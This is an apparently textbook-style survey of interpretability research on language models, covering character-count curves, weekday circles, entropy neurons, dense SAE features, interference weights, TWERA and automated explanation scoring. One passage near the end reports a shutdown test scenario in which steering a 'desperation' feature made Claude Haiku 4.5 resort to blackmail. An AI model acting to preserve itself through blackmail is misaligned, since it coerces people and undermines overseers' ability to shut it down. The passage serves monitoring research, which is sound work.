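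Removing the six dimensions raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also changed the model's character count directly, in a prompt with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. Replacing the activations with the averages for other counts changed whether it predicted a break.

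The curve is most useful for explaining the next step of the computation, where the model compares the current character count with the line width, which is represented by another curve. An *attention head*, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever its width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

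Gurnee and colleagues used their account to mislead the model. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly ones used in code.

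### Days of the week on a circle

Counting in weekdays is addition modulo 7. For example, five days after Saturday is Thursday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. They also found circles for the months in both models, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small.

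A sparse autoencoder usually hides such a circle by giving each day its own learned feature. The sparsity penalty favours this for the same reason as in the earlier example with three features in two neurons. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the penalty for each day is 1 when it has its own feature, but averages 1.27 when the features lie along the two axes. The seven features look separate, although neighbouring ones have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

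Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, reconstructing the model's activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes.

They also needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features plotted together. They called a feature *reducible* if some rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as features for different dog breeds might be. Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so they measured how close each feature came. The weekday circle was further from meeting both conditions than typical groups of entries were.

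Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the idea that the models use these circles to answer questions about adding days and months. Engels and colleagues reject only one part of the view that features are directions, the assumption that every feature has one dimension. The circle still lies in a flat two-dimensional part of the activation space, and the model can add it to other features in the usual way.

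### One curved object or many features?

The character counts can be described accurately as ten overlapping features or as one curve. The two descriptions have a similar number of parts, since the curve needs six dimensions, but the curve makes the interactions much simpler. If line width also had ten features, comparing the two sets would involve up to 100 virtual weights, while the geometric description needs a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues say that a description made only of separate features carries a "complexity tax", because it can be true but needlessly complicated.

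To use the curve, a researcher must already know what varies along it. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the counting mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They needed the learned features to discover that the model tracks line width separately from the current count. For concepts that are harder to measure, nobody may know how to order the inputs.

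A more serious objection is that anyone can draw a smooth curve through a few points, whether or not the space between them represents anything in the model. This matters less for character counts, because the 150 averages fill in the curve between the ten feature directions, but weekdays provide only seven points. Engels and colleagues reported that the circle represents time continuously, with phrases for early and late in the day shifting a weekday towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this and found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

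Gupta and colleagues studied three models and give their main results for Llama-3.1-8B. Early in the model, they moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They also measured how strongly a tiny change at any point affects later layers. This sensitivity was lowest in seven regions that extend outwards through the days like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around activations that a model normally produces, so they take the higher sensitivity between the spokes as a sign that activations there lie outside the model's normal range.

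If the spaces between days on the circle represented times of day, clock times should move the activation along the circle. In sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", almost all the variation between hours was perpendicular to the plane of the circle. The rest shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much as the hours did. When the model had to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the circle barely affected the prediction, but moving it along the perpendicular part of the difference between late and early changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

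The researchers also measured activations on nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week, and found seven clusters with little in between. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured at the name of the day, which already settles which day it is. Their test of uncertainty avoids this problem by measuring at the full stop of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The activation again mostly moved along the spokes rather than between them.

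The case against a continuous circle of time is strong, but much of what Engels and colleagues found still holds. Adding whole days requires only seven points in the right order. Seven isolated points on a circle would also score well on the tests for a two-dimensional feature, because no straight line passes through more than two of them and neither coordinate varies independently of the other. So those tests can show that the days belong together without showing that the circle is continuous. The layer also matters, since behaviour changed more smoothly when Gupta and colleagues moved the activation in a late layer.

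A circular arrangement also doesn't prove that a model computes with it, so interventions are more informative than plots. Gupta and colleagues cite work in which such shapes arise from statistical regularities in the training data, and other work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle to calculate.

There is also a theoretical case for ordinary one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features (2026)* assumes that a few features from a large dictionary are enough to describe any input. It proves that if such a system exists and the inputs are varied enough, the system is "rigid", which suggests that researchers have little freedom to choose a different one. The proof doesn't establish that language models have such a system, but the character counts fit the idea well. Only two or three of the ten features are active at once, and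 Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the range of counts in nearly the same way, apart from some extra features that also depended on line width. A stable set of features and a meaningful curve can therefore exist in the same part of a model.

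## Units understood by their effect on later computation

The character-counting features became clear once researchers sorted their inputs. Some other units are best understood by how they affect later computation, so sorting their inputs is unlikely to help.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found such a neuron while looking for neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so they expected these neurons to be important. Most were uninteresting and fired on the marker at the beginning of a text. But neuron 945, in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model, had the fifteenth-largest weights in the model and yet barely changed the score of any possible next token. Its effect also varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron, so a list of its top output tokens would be close to arbitrary. No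 later layer could use its output either, so the large weights seemed to serve no purpose.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Before the model turns the residual stream vector into scores, it applies *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The longer the vector, the more this division shrinks it. A neuron can therefore affect the scores by making the vector longer, even if it writes in a direction that the scores don't depend on.

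As a simplified example, suppose that normalisation scales every vector to length 1, and that the part of the vector that determines the scores has length 3. On its own, this part shrinks to length 1 and gives three tokens the scores 4, 2 and 0. If a neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4 that has no direct effect on the scores, the whole vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Normalisation then shrinks the part that determines the scores to length 3/5, so every score is 0.6 times what it was.

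| | Scores | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 |
| Neuron active | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 71.8%, 21.6%, 6.5% | 0.75 |

The tokens keep their order, but the model is less confident, meaning its probability is more spread out across them. *Entropy* measures this spread by adding up −p ln p over the possible tokens, where p is each token's probability.

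To test whether neuron 945 works like this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at various values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons. Higher values made the divisor much larger and raised the entropy, though in some cases they lowered it. The rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They called neuron 945 an *entropy neuron*. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction, and raising its activation lowered the entropy. They noted that fixing a neuron's activation doesn't show how the model uses it on ordinary text.

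Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the explanation by *ablation*, which means neutralising a unit to see what changes. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss in two ways:

- The *total effect* is the average size of the change when the rest of the computation proceeds as usual.
- The *direct effect* is the same average when the researchers hold the divisor in the final normalisation at its original value.

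In the example above, the direct effect is zero, because the scores stay at 4, 2 and 0 if the divisor can't change. In GPT-2 small, the direct and total effects were about the same for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. This is strong evidence that these neurons act mainly through the normalisation.

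It also requires directions that barely affect the scores. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 small, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to them. Researchers call the space these directions span an effective *null space*. Its existence is surprising because the model turns the 768 numbers of its residual stream into 50,257 scores, so one might expect every direction to matter.

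Entropy neurons also appear in other model families. The normalisation accounts for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

### When an entropy neuron fires

Stolfo and colleagues also examined what entropy neurons do on ordinary text. Wherever neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small was more active than average, they lowered its activation to the average. The loss fell slightly where the model's prediction was correct, but rose sharply where the model was confident and wrong. In one text, the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from that mistake.

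Repeated text shows more clearly what activates the neuron. When a passage occurs twice, the model can usually predict the second copy with high confidence. It does this with *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The researchers built sequences from 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens. During the second copy, they lowered the neuron's activation to its average from the first, which reduced the entropy by up to 70%. When they instead disabled three induction heads, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level in the first copy.

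The neuron responds at least partly to signs that the model is continuing repeated text, and it reduces the model's confidence when it activates. Almost any words can occur twice, so its top examples could look random. The evidence for this role is good in GPT-2 small but less complete elsewhere. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy as a rough stand-in.

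Other neurons have top output tokens that look meaningful but suggest the wrong role. Stolfo and colleagues found *token frequency neurons*, which shift each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data, because the model, on average, favours common tokens even more than their frequency warrants. The neuron's top tokens alone might suggest that its role is simply to make unusual words more likely.

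Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, yet fire far more often when the next token is a year. The researchers suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines the effects of several neurons that promote or suppress years to make a better estimate. If so, the neurons' inputs and outputs only seem to contradict each other, because these neurons correct a prediction that other neurons have made.

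Some neurons instead control an attention head, a role that can't be seen in a list of their top output tokens. Heads often attend entirely to the first token of a text, which effectively switches them off because that token contributes very little. In the medium GPT-2 model, the typical head's output from the first token was about 19 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed one layer 4 neuron's contribution to the input of a layer 5 head, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

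### Features that fire on many tokens

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to use few features at a time, but many learned features still fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Top examples don't help much in interpreting these *dense* features, since a handful of snippets can't represent a tenth of all text. It was also unclear whether dense features correspond to anything in the model or are a side effect of training the autoencoder.

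In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training method produces dense features, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, regardless of the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the training method were responsible, the new autoencoder should have had about as many dense features, but it had far fewer. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect. The result held for an autoencoder with twice as many features, and longer training didn't eliminate dense features.

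This is good evidence that something in the model's activations gives rise to dense features. It doesn't show that each one matches a separate property, and their geometry suggests that many don't. Dense features tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A learned feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to describe one quantity that can rise above or fall below a middle value. To measure this, the researchers compared features i and j by

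sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) · sim(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is the direction a feature reads, d is the direction it writes, and sim is cosine similarity. A feature's score is its highest value with any other feature. Two opposite features score close to (−1) · (−1) = 1. So would two identical ones, but the researchers checked and found no such duplicates. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

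Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense features in public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B into six groups, using an automatic test for each:

| Group | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | Activation along the feature's direction rises or falls with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence (rank correlation above 0.4 in size) |
| Context-binding | When steering changes which of two topics the model's continuation fits, the change is in the expected direction more than 75% of the time |
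| Null space | More than 20% of the direction it reads lies in the ten directions that least affect the scores |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises most, or of the 100 it lowers most, start with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the feature fires (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) |
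| Main direction of variation | It points nearly along the direction in which the activations vary most (cosine similarity above 0.75) |

The position features are easy to understand because how far along a sentence is matters for every prediction. The paragraph features didn't respond when the researchers added extra line breaks for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries.

Alphabet features are hard to recognise from their inputs but obvious from their outputs. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. It concerns the first letter of the *next* token, whereas the earlier feature for words with S concerned the current token. About a fifth of the dense features in the layer 25 autoencoder are alphabet features.

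The null-space features activate on inputs with no clear pattern and promote odd tokens that the model rarely saw in training, so neither their inputs nor their promoted tokens are informative. Since entropy neurons write to the same kind of space, Sun and colleagues removed each feature's direction from the residual stream and measured the change in entropy. Feature 14325 had a much larger effect than random features. The effect shrank when they froze the normalisation, as one would expect if the feature works like an entropy neuron. Other null-space features had a negligible effect on entropy, so the group's name describes where the features lie in the activation space, not necessarily what they do.

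Context-binding features mark different things in different texts. In one text, a pair of opposite features in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about looking for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues let the model continue a text while steering towards one feature or the other, and a second language model judged which feature's earlier passages the continuation resembled. Its judgement was inconclusive in about 4% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts.

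The features may have no fixed subject and instead mark whichever of the text's main ideas is currently active. The steering results fit this explanation well, because the continuations took up specific ideas from the text. But the features might also have a fixed meaning too abstract for anyone to describe, and Sun and colleagues say this is hard to rule out.

The six groups cover less than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of ordinary features. Others may combine two real properties, because training does little to separate features that are so often active together. The share explained depends on the cut-offs, which the researchers chose for illustration. The last group hardly explains its features, which reproduce the activations' main direction of variation, because nobody knows what that direction represents.

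### Virtual weights and interference

Researchers identified all these roles by measuring effects on the final output, but they would also like to know which later units a feature affects. They can trace this on a single prompt, as Arora and colleagues did for circuits of ordinary neurons. A general description requires connections that hold across prompts. In a convolutional network, these connections are the trained weights between neighbouring layers, so Schubert and colleagues could explain the high-low frequency detectors by reading the weights.

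In a transformer, any unit can affect any later one, because they all share the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path between two features of a cross-layer transcoder. The earlier feature's output can stay in the stream until the later feature reads it, an attention head can carry it to another token, or a third feature can pass on its effect. Only the first path has the same strength on every prompt. Its strength is the virtual weight,

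V = (sum of what the earlier feature writes before the later one reads) · (direction the later feature reads)

A virtual weight is easy to compute, but it can be large even if the two features have nothing to do with each other. The earlier example with three features in two neurons shows why. Suppose that one layer writes the features in their three directions, 120 degrees apart, and the next layer reads them in the same directions. The virtual weights between them are

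| | Read feature 1 | Read feature 2 | Read feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Write feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Write feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network only needs to pass each feature on unchanged, so the ideal table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The −0.5 entries come only from the overlap between the directions. Someone who read them as part of the network's reasoning would wrongly conclude that the network uses each feature to suppress the others. Researchers at Anthropic call such entries *interference weights*.

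Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger versions of this example in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones, as in the table. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the model's loss.

In one experiment, two models with different random starting points learned to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a network with a more complicated task, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

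Whether researchers can ignore interference depends on what they want to know. Interference weights are real connections that can affect the output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and his co-authors think these weights probably matter less for questions about alignment, but are not fully convinced. They call their note very preliminary.

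### An interference weight in a trained model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up to that note, looks for such weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text. It replaces the model's MLP layer with a transcoder and writes out every virtual weight between tokens, positions in the text, learned features and output scores. This turns 2.9 million trained parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

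The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its large size is probably a by-product of squeezing many connections through the 256 dimensions of the residual stream.

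The researchers measured two properties of each weight. Its *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. They estimated effectiveness as

½ · average over the text of Varₚ(a)

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of those contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. A large contribution to a token that has almost no chance of coming next therefore counts for little.

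The weight from "IN" to "utions" was roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight went to "T" and the second most effective to "E", and the others near the top also went to plausible endings in capital letters.

Large weights are sometimes helpful, as in a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest weights went to pieces of Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness can still leave harmful weights near the top of the list. A feature for the ends of French and other European words had large weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moved these down the list, but other harmful weights still ranked among the most effective.

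The weights into a feature can also be misleading. One feature fires strongly on line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second path through attention almost cancels the effect of position, so these weights are of little use for predicting when the feature fires.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. That is encouraging, but the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, far more than the original model had parameters. This suggests that interference is only part of why virtual weights are hard to read, at least for this transcoder's features.

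### Counting only what fires together

Measuring every weight's effect on the loss isn't practical in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to filter out interference, which is to take into account how strongly two features fire together on ordinary text. Their measure is called *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA. For an earlier feature i with activation aᵢ and a later feature j with activation aⱼ, it is

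TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, with each token weighted by how strongly the later feature fires on it. The researchers chose this weighting because features often have several meanings when they fire weakly.

Suppose that a feature has a large virtual weight to an unrelated feature and a smaller one to a related feature, and that a text has four tokens:

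| | Activations on the four tokens | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature | 4, 2, 0, 0 | | |
| Unrelated later feature | 0, 0, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Related later feature | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The unrelated feature never fires with the earlier one, so its TWERA is zero despite the larger weight. For the related feature, the average product is (4 · 3 + 2 · 1)/4 = 3.5 and the average activation is 1, so its TWERA is 0.5 · 3.5 = 1.75.

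Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights linked it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear connection with games. Sorting by TWERA instead removed many of these and kept sensible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee.

That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because features that fire together are often about the same subject, and a list based on TWERA would therefore look more coherent even if the virtual weights were noise. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that some extremely small virtual weights end up with high TWERA values, so the measure does more than remove interference. TWERA can also miss inhibition. A feature that inhibits another will rarely be active at the same time, so their TWERA can be close to zero even though the connection matters. The measure also leaves out everything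 that attention carries between tokens.

### Two features for "green"

A better test of TWERA is whether it helps predict what happens when researchers change a feature. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) begins with two features that look almost the same. Both fired when the researchers asked a model to give the colour of grass in one word.

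The two features come from a cross-layer transcoder, are in the model's middle layers, and fired on the same token of the prompt. Their top examples are mostly computer code that mentions green, and their top output tokens are all related to green.

When the researchers suppressed feature B, the model's answer changed from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A didn't change it. The later features with the highest TWERA values may explain the difference. Feature A connects to features for hex codes, which specify a colour in six characters, such as 00FF00 for pure green. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

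If this reading is right, feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. This is convincing because the connections led to a new prediction, which the experiment confirmed. It would be more convincing if they had also shown that suppressing feature B leaves the hex code unchanged, but they don't report that test.

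They describe a similar case in which the model is asked what colour a sapphire is. Three features had top output tokens that seemed related to blue. Judging by their examples and connections, one was about naming the colour blue, one about red, green and blue as a set, and one about colour in general. Only suppressing the first changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

To see whether this works more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information it received. They repeated the ranking with the features in different orders, so that the correct one appeared in each place twice. The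 score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect, 1 means that the correct feature came last, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With top examples alone, the rankings were barely better than chance. Adding the top output tokens hardly helped. Adding the later features helped more, but the gain was still modest. In a group of five, a fall from 0.457 to 0.355 improves the correct feature's average rank from about 2.8 to about 2.4.

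Ten groups is also a small sample. If each group counts equally, moving the correct feature from last place to first in just one group would lower the average by 0.1, about as much as the whole improvement. Repeating the rankings in different orders makes each group's score more reliable but doesn't add cases, and the post gives no margin of error. The researchers also chose features that looked alike, which puts the usual descriptions at a disadvantage. For a typical feature, top examples may well be more informative than 0.457 suggests.

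The test supports the limited claim that a feature's later connections can contain useful information that its examples and output tokens lack. It can't establish how large or how common the benefit is. The individual experiments with green and sapphire are better evidence than the averages because they show the difference directly. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

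They also applied the method to features related to desperation. In a standard test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Raising that feature made the model resort to blackmail, and raising the others didn't. Although this is one scenario under artificial steering, it shows that two features with similar descriptions could call for very different levels of concern when monitoring a model.

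### Finding what a neuron responds to from its weights

Weights can also reveal what makes a neuron fire when the cause is spread over a long stretch of text. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small without searching a large text collection for examples that activate them.

The difficulty is attention. An attention head takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, and the weight of each token is its own score divided by a total over all of them. How much one word contributes therefore depends on every other word. But some heads spread their attention widely and pay little regard to which words they attend to. For these heads, the total stays fairly stable from one text to another. Gibson used this as follows:

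1. Choose six such heads in the first layer.
2. Run the model on one ordinary "calibration text" and record the total for each head.
3. Treat these totals as constants. Each earlier token then adds a fixed amount to a neuron's input, scaled by its position in the text.
4. Compute this amount for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the neurons for which at least 20 tokens have a large effect.

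With the totals fixed, the six heads' combined contribution to a neuron is approximately

Σᵢ posᵢ · c(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, c(xᵢ) is the amount that token adds, and posᵢ is the share of attention that its position receives. Gibson computed this for a neuron firing on the word "the" in the middle of a text.

For neuron 704, the tokens that add most include "London", "BBC", "favour", "colour" and "centre". Those that subtract most include "Texas", "mom", "favor", "color" and "center". The neuron appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Someone who looked only at the current word might see the neuron fire on "the" in one text but not in another, with no visible reason for the difference.

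The calibration text supplies only the totals, so it doesn't need to contain any British or American spellings, and the neuron doesn't need to fire on it. This avoids much of the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. A person still has to decide what the listed tokens have in common, and some, such as "keen" and "Isis", fit the label only loosely.

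The approximation is good for the six heads. Separating the effects of position and content typically misplaces about 5% of a head's attention. Treating the totals as constants is riskier for unusual text such as computer code, where common words like "the" are rare and the totals for some heads are far from their usual values. The method also depends on the heads being in the first layer, where their input is the tokens themselves. In later layers, the input combines the outputs of all earlier components, which makes it much harder to assign a fixed contribution to each word.

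## Telling real structure from imagined structure

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

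*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system that has no relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, a BERT model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe trained on the activations distinguishes positive sentences from negative ones with some success. The model has learned nothing about language, but its random weights still turn each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe can pick up on words like "awful".

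Beating chance is therefore too easy a test. A fairer test is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and attribute to training only the additional structure found in the trained network. Such a baseline is called a *null model*. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network or use a partly trained copy.

### How language models score explanations

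Researchers often have language models label units, usually with a method OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. One model reads excerpts that activate a unit and writes an explanation, and a model then uses the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other text. The original score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Two methods that need less compute give a judge model simpler tasks. In *detection*, it picks out the excerpts that activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and identifies whether those tokens activate the unit.

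EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, treats an explanation as a classifier, which should accept text that activates the feature and reject text that doesn't. One of its examples is a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the explanation for this feature is just "the word 'stop'", and that a collection of 1,000 excerpts divides as follows:

| | Contains "stop" | Doesn't contain "stop" |
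|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 20 | 0 |
| Feature is silent | 80 | 900 |

The explanation fits every top example, because all 20 excerpts that activate the feature contain "stop". The feature's specificity to the word, as defined earlier, is therefore 100%. However, the feature activates on only 20 of the 100 inputs that the explanation describes, so its sensitivity is 20%.

An automated score could easily hide this. Suppose the judge sees ten excerpts that activate the feature and ten random ones that don't. It gets the first ten right. Only 80 of the 980 excerpts that don't activate the feature contain "stop", so it makes an average of 0.8 mistakes on the other ten. Its accuracy is 96%, even though four out of five excerpts that fit the explanation don't activate the feature. To expose the error, the test needs to include excerpts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature.

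### How often features miss their own concept

A narrower explanation would fix the "stop" example, but no simple description would help with a feature that has a gap, like the S feature that misses "short". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two problems by leaving out the explanation. They give a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, ask it for ten similar texts, and count how many also activate the feature.

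In Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 entries and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in the smaller autoencoders tested, including nested (Matryoshka) ones. A high automated interpretability score did not guarantee that an individual feature was sensitive. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

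The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human annotators compared some of them with the original excerpts without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate their feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating excerpts.

Tian and colleagues found that only about 6% of well-scored features had poor sensitivity. But they excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the features they sampled from the million-entry dictionaries. This figure therefore describes the more common and probably simpler features.

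Turner, Jermyn and Batson got much worse results when they tested three features from Claude 3 Sonnet against their labels. Anthropic had presented these features, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, as examples. Each failed to fire on most of the snippets that Claude rated as highly relevant to its concept. The brain science feature didn't fire on a passage about how nerve fibres regrow, and the tourism feature didn't fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

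The two results are compatible because many features may respond reliably to something narrower than their labels suggest. For example, a passage on nerve fibres fits the label "brain science" but may look nothing like the texts that usually activate the feature. Anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm relies on its label, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

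Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weight test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, which had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
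- the same, except that the model kept its trained tables for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector as input each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and then acted as judge. The main score was the AUROC from fuzzing, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

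The trained and randomised models had similar interpretability scores, and both were far from the control. Standard reconstruction measures showed broadly the same pattern, which held across model sizes and layers. A researcher couldn't have told from the average interpretability score alone whether the underlying network had learned anything.

The features themselves were easier to tell apart. In one fully randomised model, a feature fired on the token "Stark" in the names Tony Stark, Starkville and Stark Raving Solutions. The language model explained it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. The feature does respond consistently to a single token, but the connection to authority is imaginary.

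Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised models, because their features mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

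A random network can yield such features because text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders extract. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same strengths along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with ReLU make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect explains the result.

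An early version of the paper concluded that sparse autoencoders may give only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version concludes more narrowly that high average scores are insufficient proof of learned computation, and says the result doesn't show that autoencoders fail on trained models. This fits the evidence better, since the entropy measure did show a difference. Bricken and colleagues had also tested their one-layer model with random weights, and found its features much less interpretable than the trained model's. They used MLP activations instead of the residual stream, which might account for some of the disagreement.

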